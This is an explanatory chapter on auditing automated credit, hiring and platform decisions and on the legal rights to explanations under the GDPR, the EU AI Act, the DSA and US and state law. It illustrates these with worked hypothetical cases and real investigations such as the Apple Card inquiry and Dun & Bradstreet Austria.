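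The company might refuse to share all this because competitors would want to know the setting too. It might also lack the figures, because software can find the best route for each car without adding up the effects on a town. According to Google Research, all the leading navigation products route vehicles individually, and none yet optimises traffic across the whole system. Google has begun to test system-wide optimisation in a large real-world study that coordinates a small fraction of trips to spread traffic out.

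The company could give the council hourly totals without disclosing any driver's journey, and run its software on a map with the proposed speed limit to predict the result. The council could also do its own count of cars at the edge of town, but it would not know how many of them would have stayed on the highway without the software's advice.

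## Audit results and investigations

The council's questions are about thousands of trips, and many questions about lenders and employers also concern large numbers of decisions. An audit is a systematic examination of a system over many cases against stated criteria. An investigation is a search for the cause of a particular complaint or accident, though it may include an audit.

An auditor could check whether Dana's lender treats groups of applicants alike, whether its system works as claimed, or whether the reasons in its letters are true. Some of these results would help Dana much more than others.

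### Comparing groups

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 500 from group B apply in a year. The lender approves 600 from group A and 225 from group B, which gives approval rates of 60% and 45%. Auditors often divide the lower rate by the higher one:

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

If the lender had approved 300 people from group B, the ratio would be 1. In hiring, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, stress that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination.

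A reader can't tell from a ratio of 0.75 or 1 whether Dana's file held an error. Emil's file did contain one, a missed payment that never happened. If he belongs to group B and the lender corrects his file and approves him, group B's approvals rise from 225 to 226 and the ratio from 0.750 to 0.753, a change nobody reading the audit would notice.

The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ, either. An auditor could look for a reason by comparing applicants with similar payment records.

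| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 560 of 800 approved (70%) | 175 of 250 approved (70%) |
| Missed payments | 40 of 200 approved (20%) | 50 of 250 approved (20%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 approved (60%) | 225 of 500 approved (45%) |

In these figures, the lender approves people with similar records at the same rate in each group, and the whole gap arises because missed payments are more common in group B. The table shows Dana that applicants with a missed payment are much less likely to be approved. But the lender approved 90 people who had missed payments, and the table doesn't show what set them apart from her.

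### Checking that the system works

The lender might advertise that 95% of the borrowers it approves repay their loans. An auditor follows the 825 approved loans, finds that 784 borrowers repaid, and confirms the claim.

Dana is among the 675 people the lender refused. Nobody knows how many of them would have repaid, because none of them got a loan. The audit could confirm the lender's claim even if hundreds of the refusals were mistaken. To find out how many were, the lender would have to approve some applicants who score below 580 and see whether they repay.

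### Checking that the explanations are true

Researchers have tested Facebook's and TikTok's explanations from outside, using volunteers or automated accounts. An auditor with access to the lender's system can test its letters more directly. Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a complicated model, and each refusal letter names a change that would have led to approval. The auditor could proceed as follows:

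1. Draw 200 refusals at random.
2. For each one, retrieve the applicant's file and the version of the model that made the decision.
3. Make the change named in the letter and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the model again and record whether the refusal becomes an approval.

If 180 of the 200 refusals become approvals, 90% of the statements are correct. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, so the auditor should also publish a 95% confidence interval, which here is about 85% to 93%.

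Under the old formula, a letter telling Dana that she needed a debt share of 32% would pass, because she would then score 581. A letter that said 33% would fail, because she would score 578 and the lender would still refuse her. Dana could work this out herself from a published formula, but not from a model she can't run. In that case, the auditor can vouch for the explanation.

How much the 90% should reassure her depends on which statements failed. If the sample contained 20 joint applications, and 18 of the 20 failures were among them, the letters would be right for 178 of the 180 people who applied alone (99%) but for only 2 of the 20 joint applications (10%). An auditor who published only the overall figure would give joint applicants far too much confidence in their letters.

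The test also has to match the claim in the letter. Goran's two missed payments lowered his score more than anything else, but without them he would still score only 558, which is too low for approval. A letter that calls them the main reason is true, but an auditor who expected him to be approved without them would wrongly mark it false.

Emil's original refusal shows a more serious gap. If his letter named the missed payment, the auditor would remove it from his file, get a score of 588 and record the explanation as true. The explanation would match the file, but the file is wrong because Emil never missed a payment. To catch that mistake, the auditor would have to compare files with bank statements or other outside records.

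### The Apple Card complaints

In August 2019, Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card that people could apply for on an iPhone and start using within minutes. On 7 November, the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share ownership of property. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's. He added that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction", as quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

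The bank's customer service agent could not explain the algorithm to Hansson or give a reason for the difference in limits. The bank also made new customers wait six months before they could get a higher limit. Within days of the complaints, it reviewed both couples' files and dropped the waiting period. It also raised the women's limits to match their husbands', but this did not explain why the original limits were so low.

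The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, investigated and published its findings 16 months later in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It read several thousand pages of records and interviewed witnesses and complainants. It looked for two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, where a lender intentionally uses a characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group.

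The regulator also analysed nearly 400,000 applications that New Yorkers made between the card's launch and the first complaints. It used regression, a statistical method that can compare applicants on many characteristics at once, whereas the table above compares them on payment records alone. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind.

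The regulator then asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. The bank could do so every time, citing factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories. For instance, one might be named on the mortgage while the other had only one credit card.

The bank was therefore able to explain its decisions, but the complainants hadn't received those explanations. US law required lenders to give reasons only when they denied credit, and many of the complainants had been approved for a card, but with a disappointing limit. The regulator concluded that the bank seemed unprepared for customers' surprise, and that its lack of transparency had caused avoidable confusion. The data did not support Hansson's suspicion of sex discrimination. But he was right to complain that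 nobody could tell him the reason for the difference, and comparing women with men as groups could not have provided that reason.

The regulator's report gives no figures from the regression, so outsiders can't check that analysis. The regulator found the bank's reasons consistent with the bank's credit policy, but the report describes no test in which anyone changed a stated factor and rescored the application. Regression also doesn't check whether each file is accurate, and the report cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission finding that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. The regulator also cautions that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality, because income and credit history reflect past discrimination.

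Apple and the bank also added a page to the card's website describing the data behind credit decisions, and started a programme called Path to Apple Card that gave some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for getting approved. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them. Neither change would explain an individual decision to someone in the position of Hansson's wife, because the web page was general and the programme was for people the bank had refused.

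### New York City's hiring law

The Apple Card investigation began with complaints. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) instead requires regular audits of software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Since enforcement began in July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit no more than a year old, and must post a summary of the results before they use the software. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists what they must publish:

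- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the software
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants in each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these
- each category's selection rate, or the share of its members who scored above the median
- each category's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the highest category's rate
- the number of people whose category is unknown

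Employers must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the software assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It must also explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but employers don't have to offer one.

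The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows 0.75 can publish the figure and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. A rejected candidate can find out how people in her category fared, but the employer doesn't have to tell her why the software gave her a low score.

Ratios for small categories are also unstable. In one of the city's worked examples, the software selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. It selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789 compared with white men, the most selected category. Selecting one more Native American woman would have raised that ratio to 0.90.

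Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices. In late 2023, 155 students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Unsuccessful searches often involved clicking through 17 or more pages. None of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

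These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders can't see how it uses the software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices employers sent by email or post.

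Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In the 2023 sample, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 13 reports in the 2023 sample averaged about 30 ratios each, and an audit with one low ratio out of 30 counts as 100% by the first measure and 3% by the second. Published audits may also be unusually favourable, since auditors said in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

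Missing data can make even an accurately calculated ratio misleading. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assigning everyone in the unknown category to one group at a time. If the lender had another 100 applicants of unknown group, and all of them belonged to group B, the results could range between these extremes:

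| | Group B's approvals | Approval rate | Ratio to group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants only | 225 of 500 | 45% | 0.75 |
| Lender refused all 100 others | 225 of 600 | 37.5% | 0.63 |
| Lender approved all 100 others | 325 of 600 | 54.2% | 0.90 |

By this method, 70% of the hiring ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

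Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies, so the published ratio may mostly describe applicants to other firms. Some auditors used invented data, including scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the software treats real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

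The city's enforcement did little to correct these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When they rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. DLA Piper reports that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

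By November 2026 the department had more money and staff, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, was pursuing companies more aggressively. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to take stock of their hiring software. Stricter enforcement could make the audits easier to find and more accurate, but candidates would still get group statistics rather than reasons for their rejection.

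### Independent audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), auditors must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether these services comply with their duties under the Act. These duties include giving statements of reasons and explaining advertisements and recommendations, so auditors can check explanations on a very large scale.

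An auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the legal text in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). Platforms published the first reports at the end of 2024 and most of the second round a year later. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) compares the opinions in the two rounds.

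| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall verdicts look much worse. In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat's was fully positive, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A few failures are apparently enough for a negative overall opinion, so a platform that failed 3 of 50 duties, or 6%, might still receive one. To find out how a platform's explanations were judged, readers have to look up the opinion on the duty to explain. KPMG, which publishes Compact, has a stake in how people see these audits because it audited TikTok in the first round.

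A positive opinion doesn't necessarily mean that the auditor tested whether explanations were true. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. The DSA Observatory compared audits of eight platforms on the duty to let influencers declare commercial posts. The auditors judged all eight compliant, although they had interpreted the duty differently and tested it with unequal rigour. On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked only procedures and paperwork, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Only X received any negative opinions on the systemic-risk duties in the first round.

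If Navigator were large enough for Article 37 to apply, its auditor might take 150 suspension notices and check that each one named a hazard, cited a rule and linked to the appeal form. All 150 could pass even if 30 of them (20%) named hazards that did not exist. A second auditor might find those errors by comparing the same notices with charts and recent photographs.

Britni could use the second auditor's result in her appeal, because it would show that Navigator often names hazards that aren't there. She would still need evidence about the Marshy Inlet to win. She might also struggle to find the result, since these reports can be long and technical. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) on X is 86 pages long, including an appendix on test procedures and sampling.

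### Investigating a single accident

In the Model-U accident case by Kelley and colleagues, an investigation traces a crash to an adversarial attack, and the company's public statement isn't reassuring enough. Workshop participants discuss what different people need to know, how open the company should be, and how to tell people about a remote possibility of error.

Investigators can establish what caused a particular car crash, but they can't tell from one crash how many other cars are at risk. An auditor who compares groups has the opposite problem. Suppose a car crashed because an attacker put stickers on a road sign and the car misread it. People would have different questions about the crash, and the company would need different evidence to answer each one.

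| Person | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Was the crash my fault? | Logs of what the car detected and who was steering |
| Another owner | Could my car do this? | Tests of the same sign on each version of the software |
| The safety regulator | Is the company's account true? | The original logs, and a car on which to repeat the test |
| A pedestrian | Is it safe to cross in front of a Model-U? | An independent test of the repaired software |

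Saying that such attacks are extremely rare would answer none of these questions. Even if attacks cause a crash on only one trip in 10 million, 100,000 cars that each make 1,000 trips a year would make 100 million trips and have about ten crashes. The past rate is also a poor guide to the future, because other people can copy the attack once they know how it works.

The company could reassure people more by describing the cause in plain words, naming the affected software versions and publishing an independent test of the repair. If the repair isn't ready, the exact sticker pattern would help an attacker more than an owner. The company could give the pattern to the regulator and tell owners to drive the car themselves until the update arrives.

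## What the law requires, and at which moment

Audits mostly inform regulators and the public. What Dana can find out about her own refusal depends on the law where she lives and on whether she asks. Some laws require a company to give information before it uses a system, and others require it to do so when it refuses someone. Some of the most detailed explanations are required only if the person asks.

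| Law | Before use | With or soon after a refusal | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | The logic of the automated decisions and their likely consequences | Nothing specific | The procedure and principles the company actually applied |
| AI Act (EU) | That the company uses a high-risk system | Nothing specific | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado's act, from January 2027 | That the company uses such software | What the company decided, and the software's role | The kinds and sources of data, correction and human review |
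| California's rules, from January 2027 | How the software works and how to opt out | Nothing specific | The logic and outcome in the person's case |
| US credit law | Nothing specific | The main reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | The main reasons, if the lender has not sent them |

Online platforms have further duties under the Digital Services Act, such as the statement of reasons that Navigator would owe Britni.

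### The dispute over the GDPR

Three articles of the GDPR require, in the same words, that a company making automated decisions about a person give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and envisaged consequences for her. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a credit agency, and Article 15 when she asks for information about her data.

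Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't list an explanation among these safeguards. Recital 71 does mention a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but a recital helps interpret a law and can't create a right by itself.

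Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR entitles people only to a general description of the system. The legislators had put the right to an explanation of the decision in a recital and left it out of the binding text. Wachter and colleagues argued that an Article 13 notice can describe only the system because it comes before the decision. Article 15 has the same wording, so they thought it should cover the same general information.

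Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued that nobody can properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. She also gave more weight to the recital and to regulators' guidelines. Much of the dispute depended on whether the same words could require more after a decision than before it.

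In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely took the second view. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

### Before the system is used

The judgment did not settle how much a company must disclose in advance. The Court described the right to ask and the earlier notices as parts of a whole, but before Dana applies, she can expect only a general explanation of the scoring and how it could affect her.

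Colorado will require less under the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions that companies make from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and insurance. It covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision, for example by scoring or ranking people. Companies must give clear notice that they use such software and tell people how to get more information. A prominent link near the application form is enough, and the notice doesn't have to describe how the software works.

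The definition seems to cover the lender's original formula if software calculates the score, though the formula may not count as AI in the EU. But Colorado's act excludes advertising, product recommendations, search and content moderation, so it would not help Britni or Ines.

The act replaces a 2024 law that required companies to do much more internal checking. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, businesses had criticised that law's broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments, in which a company examines a system's likely effects. The new act drops these duties and concentrates on what companies must tell people. An impact assessment might have led the lender to correct a fault before Dana applied, though it would not have told her why she was refused.

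Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. The AI company xAI had challenged the old law, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that xAI's pending case could still delay the new one. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a Trump administration executive order challenging state AI laws has further complicated the situation.

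Colorado's attorney general has nevertheless continued to prepare the rules on disclosures and human review that he must adopt by the day the act takes effect in January. His office published a first draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft proposes detailed standards for three things the act leaves fairly open: when software "materially influences" a decision, what a company must disclose after an adverse outcome, and what counts as meaningful human review.

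California's privacy agency requires companies to explain more in advance. Before using automated decision-making software for a significant decision, such as whom to hire, a company must explain the software's specific purpose, which categories of personal data affect the output, and how the company uses that output. It must also describe what happens to people who opt out. Companies can avoid offering the opt-out in some cases, for instance by letting people appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision. The rules apply only if the software replaces human decision-making or comes close to doing so. Companies that already use such software must comply by 1 January 2027.

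These rules would probably not help Dana if she applied for a loan in California, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law covers. They are much more likely to help a job applicant rejected by software.

The people who operate a system also need information before they start. The EU AI Act provides for this through the instructions for use in Article 13 and staff training. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, still obliges companies to "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Cooley was therefore right that the substance of the training duty remains.

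### With the decision, or soon after

US lenders must explain refusals of credit whether or not they use AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give the applicant its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

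The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, an American lender couldn't just tell Dana that she scored 563 and needed 580, because failing to reach the minimum score isn't a specific enough reason. But the official commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant hadn't lived at her address long enough.

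The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the averages at Dana's lender were as follows.

| Points | Income | Debt share | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +12 | −24 | −25 | 563 |
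| Average near the minimum | +10 | −20 | −10 | 580 |
| Average of all applicants | +14 | −6 | −8 | 600 |

Dana is 15 points behind people near the minimum on missed payments and 4 points behind them on debt share. She is 17 points behind all applicants on missed payments and 18 points behind them on debt share. Two lenders with the same formula and the same applicants could therefore both follow the commentary and put different reasons first.

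If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and tell Emil that he can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. This information would be more useful to him because he could then find out that the report wrongly lists a missed payment.

In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex algorithms. It said that a lender can't use a model so opaque that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, and can't choose the nearest reason on a standard form if it isn't the real one. The circulars interpret the law but don't have the force of law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so a change in the Bureau's guidance would not remove it.

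Colorado's new act covers many more kinds of decision, but requires less explanation of each one. Within 30 days of a decision that leads to an adverse outcome, a company must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information. The 2024 law would have required the principal reasons for the decision, but this provision of the new act doesn't mention them. Unless the final rules demand more, a landlord might comply without telling a rejected applicant what made her a high risk, by writing, "We declined your application because our screening software rated it as high risk, and we followed the rating."

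A Colorado lender has to satisfy both state and federal rules, but it can do so in one letter by adding a brief statement about the software, and directions for exercising the state rights, to the notice that federal law already requires.

Colorado's act goes further in one respect than the credit rules as they applied to the Apple Card complaints. Under the act, an adverse outcome can include much worse terms than similar people receive, if those terms are likely to limit someone's access to a service. A customer with a very low credit limit might therefore be entitled to a description even if the bank approved her for a card.

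The GDPR doesn't require companies to send reasons with a refusal. Under an EU consumer credit directive whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lenders must tell refused applicants if the refusal was based on automated processing, and inform them of their right to a human assessment. Applicants can also ask for a clear explanation of the credit assessment.

### The 10-euro phone contract

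The case that reached the Court of Justice began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract, or an extension of one, costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and judged it too low.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret. It had already told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this information did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

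D&B provided nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B should give her. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that D&B had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex
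- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers.

The Viennese court noted that the score D&B had disclosed suggested CK had very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. It asked the Court of Justice what information she was entitled to, and whether that information had to be enough for her to verify the explanation.

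D&B had only produced CK's credit score, and the phone operator had refused her. The Court had considered a similar arrangement in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision under Article 22 if another company's decision depends heavily on it, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government.

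### Why a formula is not enough

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. D&B also had to make the explanation concise, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court reasoned that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't make full use of their right to contest it.

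A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, even if it is accurate, because it is not concise and intelligible. The Court did not accept complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation, so a company with a complicated model must find a simpler way to describe what the model did. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the company used.

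The complete description Selbst and Powles had in mind would therefore not be enough for a complicated model, because the person would have to work out the result herself. For Dana's original formula, a worked calculation with her own figures would be short and easy to follow.

The Court suggested that a national court could also find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't use the term. Suppose the lender now uses a complicated model and sends Dana one of these replies.

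| Reply | How it compares with the judgment |
|---|---|
| "We gave your data equal weight", when the model did not | Describes a procedure that the lender did not apply |
| The model's code and all its weights | Accurate, but neither concise nor intelligible |
| "With a debt share of 32%, we would have approved you" | Shows the effect of one change, but not which other data counted |
| "We used your income, debts and payment record. A debt share of 32% or a clean record would have led to approval" | Probably enough, if it is true |

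The word "actually" in the judgment makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If D&B's real assessment of CK differed from the score it had sent her, she was entitled to see the real assessment and have the difference explained.

The judgment gives CK less help in telling whether an explanation is true. People can check the facts about themselves, because Article 15 separately entitles them to a copy of their data. Emil could find the false record of a missed payment that way. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a right to see other people's scores, so she may have to rely on a regulator or a court to check how D&B used her data.

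### Trade secrets

D&B's main defence had been secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court ruled that this blanket exception is incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Dana's lender, for example, could ask to keep its exact weights secret, but it couldn't use that as a reason to tell her nothing.

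Colorado's act doesn't require anyone to disclose a trade secret to a consumer, and it initially lets the company decide what counts as one. A company that withholds information on this ground only has to tell the consumer that it has done so. She can't judge whether the claim is justified, and the act doesn't provide for routine review.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR's right depends on how automated the decision is, so Dana might not have it if a loan officer makes the final decision. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, many lawyers thought that Article 22 did not apply if a person genuinely examined each case, even if that person tended to trust the machine too much. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this gap in protection but may not have closed it.

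Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a person makes the decision. According to the text in *Article 86* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a person can ask for an explanation if all of the following are true:

- A company or public body made a decision about her on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output.
- The system is one of those listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits but, for this purpose, not critical infrastructure.
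- The decision has legal effects or affects her similarly significantly.
- She considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Dana is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The loan officer might tell her that the model recommended refusal because of her debts and missed payment, and that the officer had checked her bank statements and agreed. She would then know how much the officer contributed, which she could not learn from an explanation of the model alone.

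It is debatable how much the AI must have influenced the decision. A recital refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use that could substantially influence the result. They also argue that a company can't avoid the duty by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

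### When Article 86 takes effect

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. The July amendments left that date unchanged. They postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The law firm Steptoe confirms that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

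In practice, the right probably has no effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. This argument is open to dispute because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This seems to exempt every listed system in use today from everything in the Act except its outright prohibitions.

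This conclusion comes from reading the provisions together. The amending regulation doesn't discuss the effect on Article 86, so a court could still disagree.

If it is correct, some people will wait much longer than December 2027. Suppose Dana's lender starts using its model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design. She might be unable to rely on Article 86 even in 2029. The exemption also covers later copies of a model that was already on the market, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, the GDPR will remain the more useful law for most people who want an explanation.

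### What Americans can request afterwards

Under California's new rules, a person can ask how the software used her data to produce its output about her, and what the outcome was. The company must explain the logic in a way she can understand. This is close to what the Court of Justice required for CK, although California lets companies withhold trade secrets.

A person in Colorado can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data it used. The company only has to supply what the developer has given it. The version number would help an investigator reproduce the decision, but Dana wouldn't learn much from it.

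She can also ask how to correct false information and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction covers facts but not scores or predictions, so Emil could have the false missed payment removed but couldn't demand a particular score. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply follow the software. The reviewer also needs access to the principal factors behind the output, but the list of things the company must tell the person who asked for the review doesn't include them.

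Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's act. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation that he thinks it can correct, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. People in the EU can take a company to court themselves, as CK did, but that can be slow. When the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years had passed since the first judgment in her favour, and the court in Vienna still had to decide exactly what D&B must tell her.

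## Choosing what to explain at which moment

The law sets minimum requirements, and companies decide where to put the rest of their explanations. Kelley and Woodruff recommend taking anything that isn't critical at the moment of decision out of the notice and moving it elsewhere. The full case for doing this depends on four claims:

1. People need more information than they can absorb when they learn of a decision.
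2. Some of that information is the same for every decision.
3. A company can give people that part earlier, and they will remember it or find it again when they need it.
4. What remains in the notice is enough for them to contest the decision.

If all four are true, people lose nothing when the notice gets shorter.

### How much people can absorb

Britni gets her notification while paddling and can take in only a sentence or two, whereas Dana can sit down with her letter at home and read it twice. The letter can also start with the essentials and continue with details for anyone who wants them, which designers call progressive disclosure. Navigator therefore has a much stronger reason than the lender to move information out of the notice.

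Explanations of any length can also fail because of how people write them. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students to explain an AI tool that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Most of the students had some experience in data science or software engineering. In the second of two experiments, 70 of them wrote a handbook for the nurses and volunteers who would use the tool, and a handout for patients about a single result.

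The researchers judged that 86% of the handouts and 84% of the handbooks would make sense only to machine learning experts. No nurses or patients tested them, so real readers might have understood more or less than the researchers expected. But if the handbooks were as hard to follow as the handouts, moving a paragraph from one to the other would not have made it clearer.

One of the better handouts summed up the result in 41 words, with the name of the disease, its effect on the eye and advice to see a specialist urgently. According to Nahar and colleagues, even the good handouts contained more information than the clinicians they had spoken to would want. Clinicians usually give patients the result, the next step and a number to call with questions.

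That is a good argument for short notices, but it works better for a diagnosis than for a refusal. The patient can act on the result without knowing why the tool produced it, because a specialist will examine her eyes again. Nobody will look at Dana's application again unless she asks, and she needs the reasons to decide whether to ask.

### What is the same for everyone

Much of what people might want to know, such as how Navigator judges safety or where the lender gets its data, stays the same from one decision to the next. A company could explain these things early, but sometimes it's better to wait until they matter to the user. Google PAIR gives the example of a navigation app that updates its traffic data only once an hour. This is true for every trip, but it matters most to someone with a plane to catch, so Google PAIR suggests telling her when she enters the airport as her destination.

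General descriptions of complicated models also have to simplify, capturing the main patterns and leaving out unusual cases. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards and the technology researcher Michael Veale reasoned that people who find a decision odd are more likely than average to have unusual data. The simplified description may therefore be wrong for the people who want an explanation.

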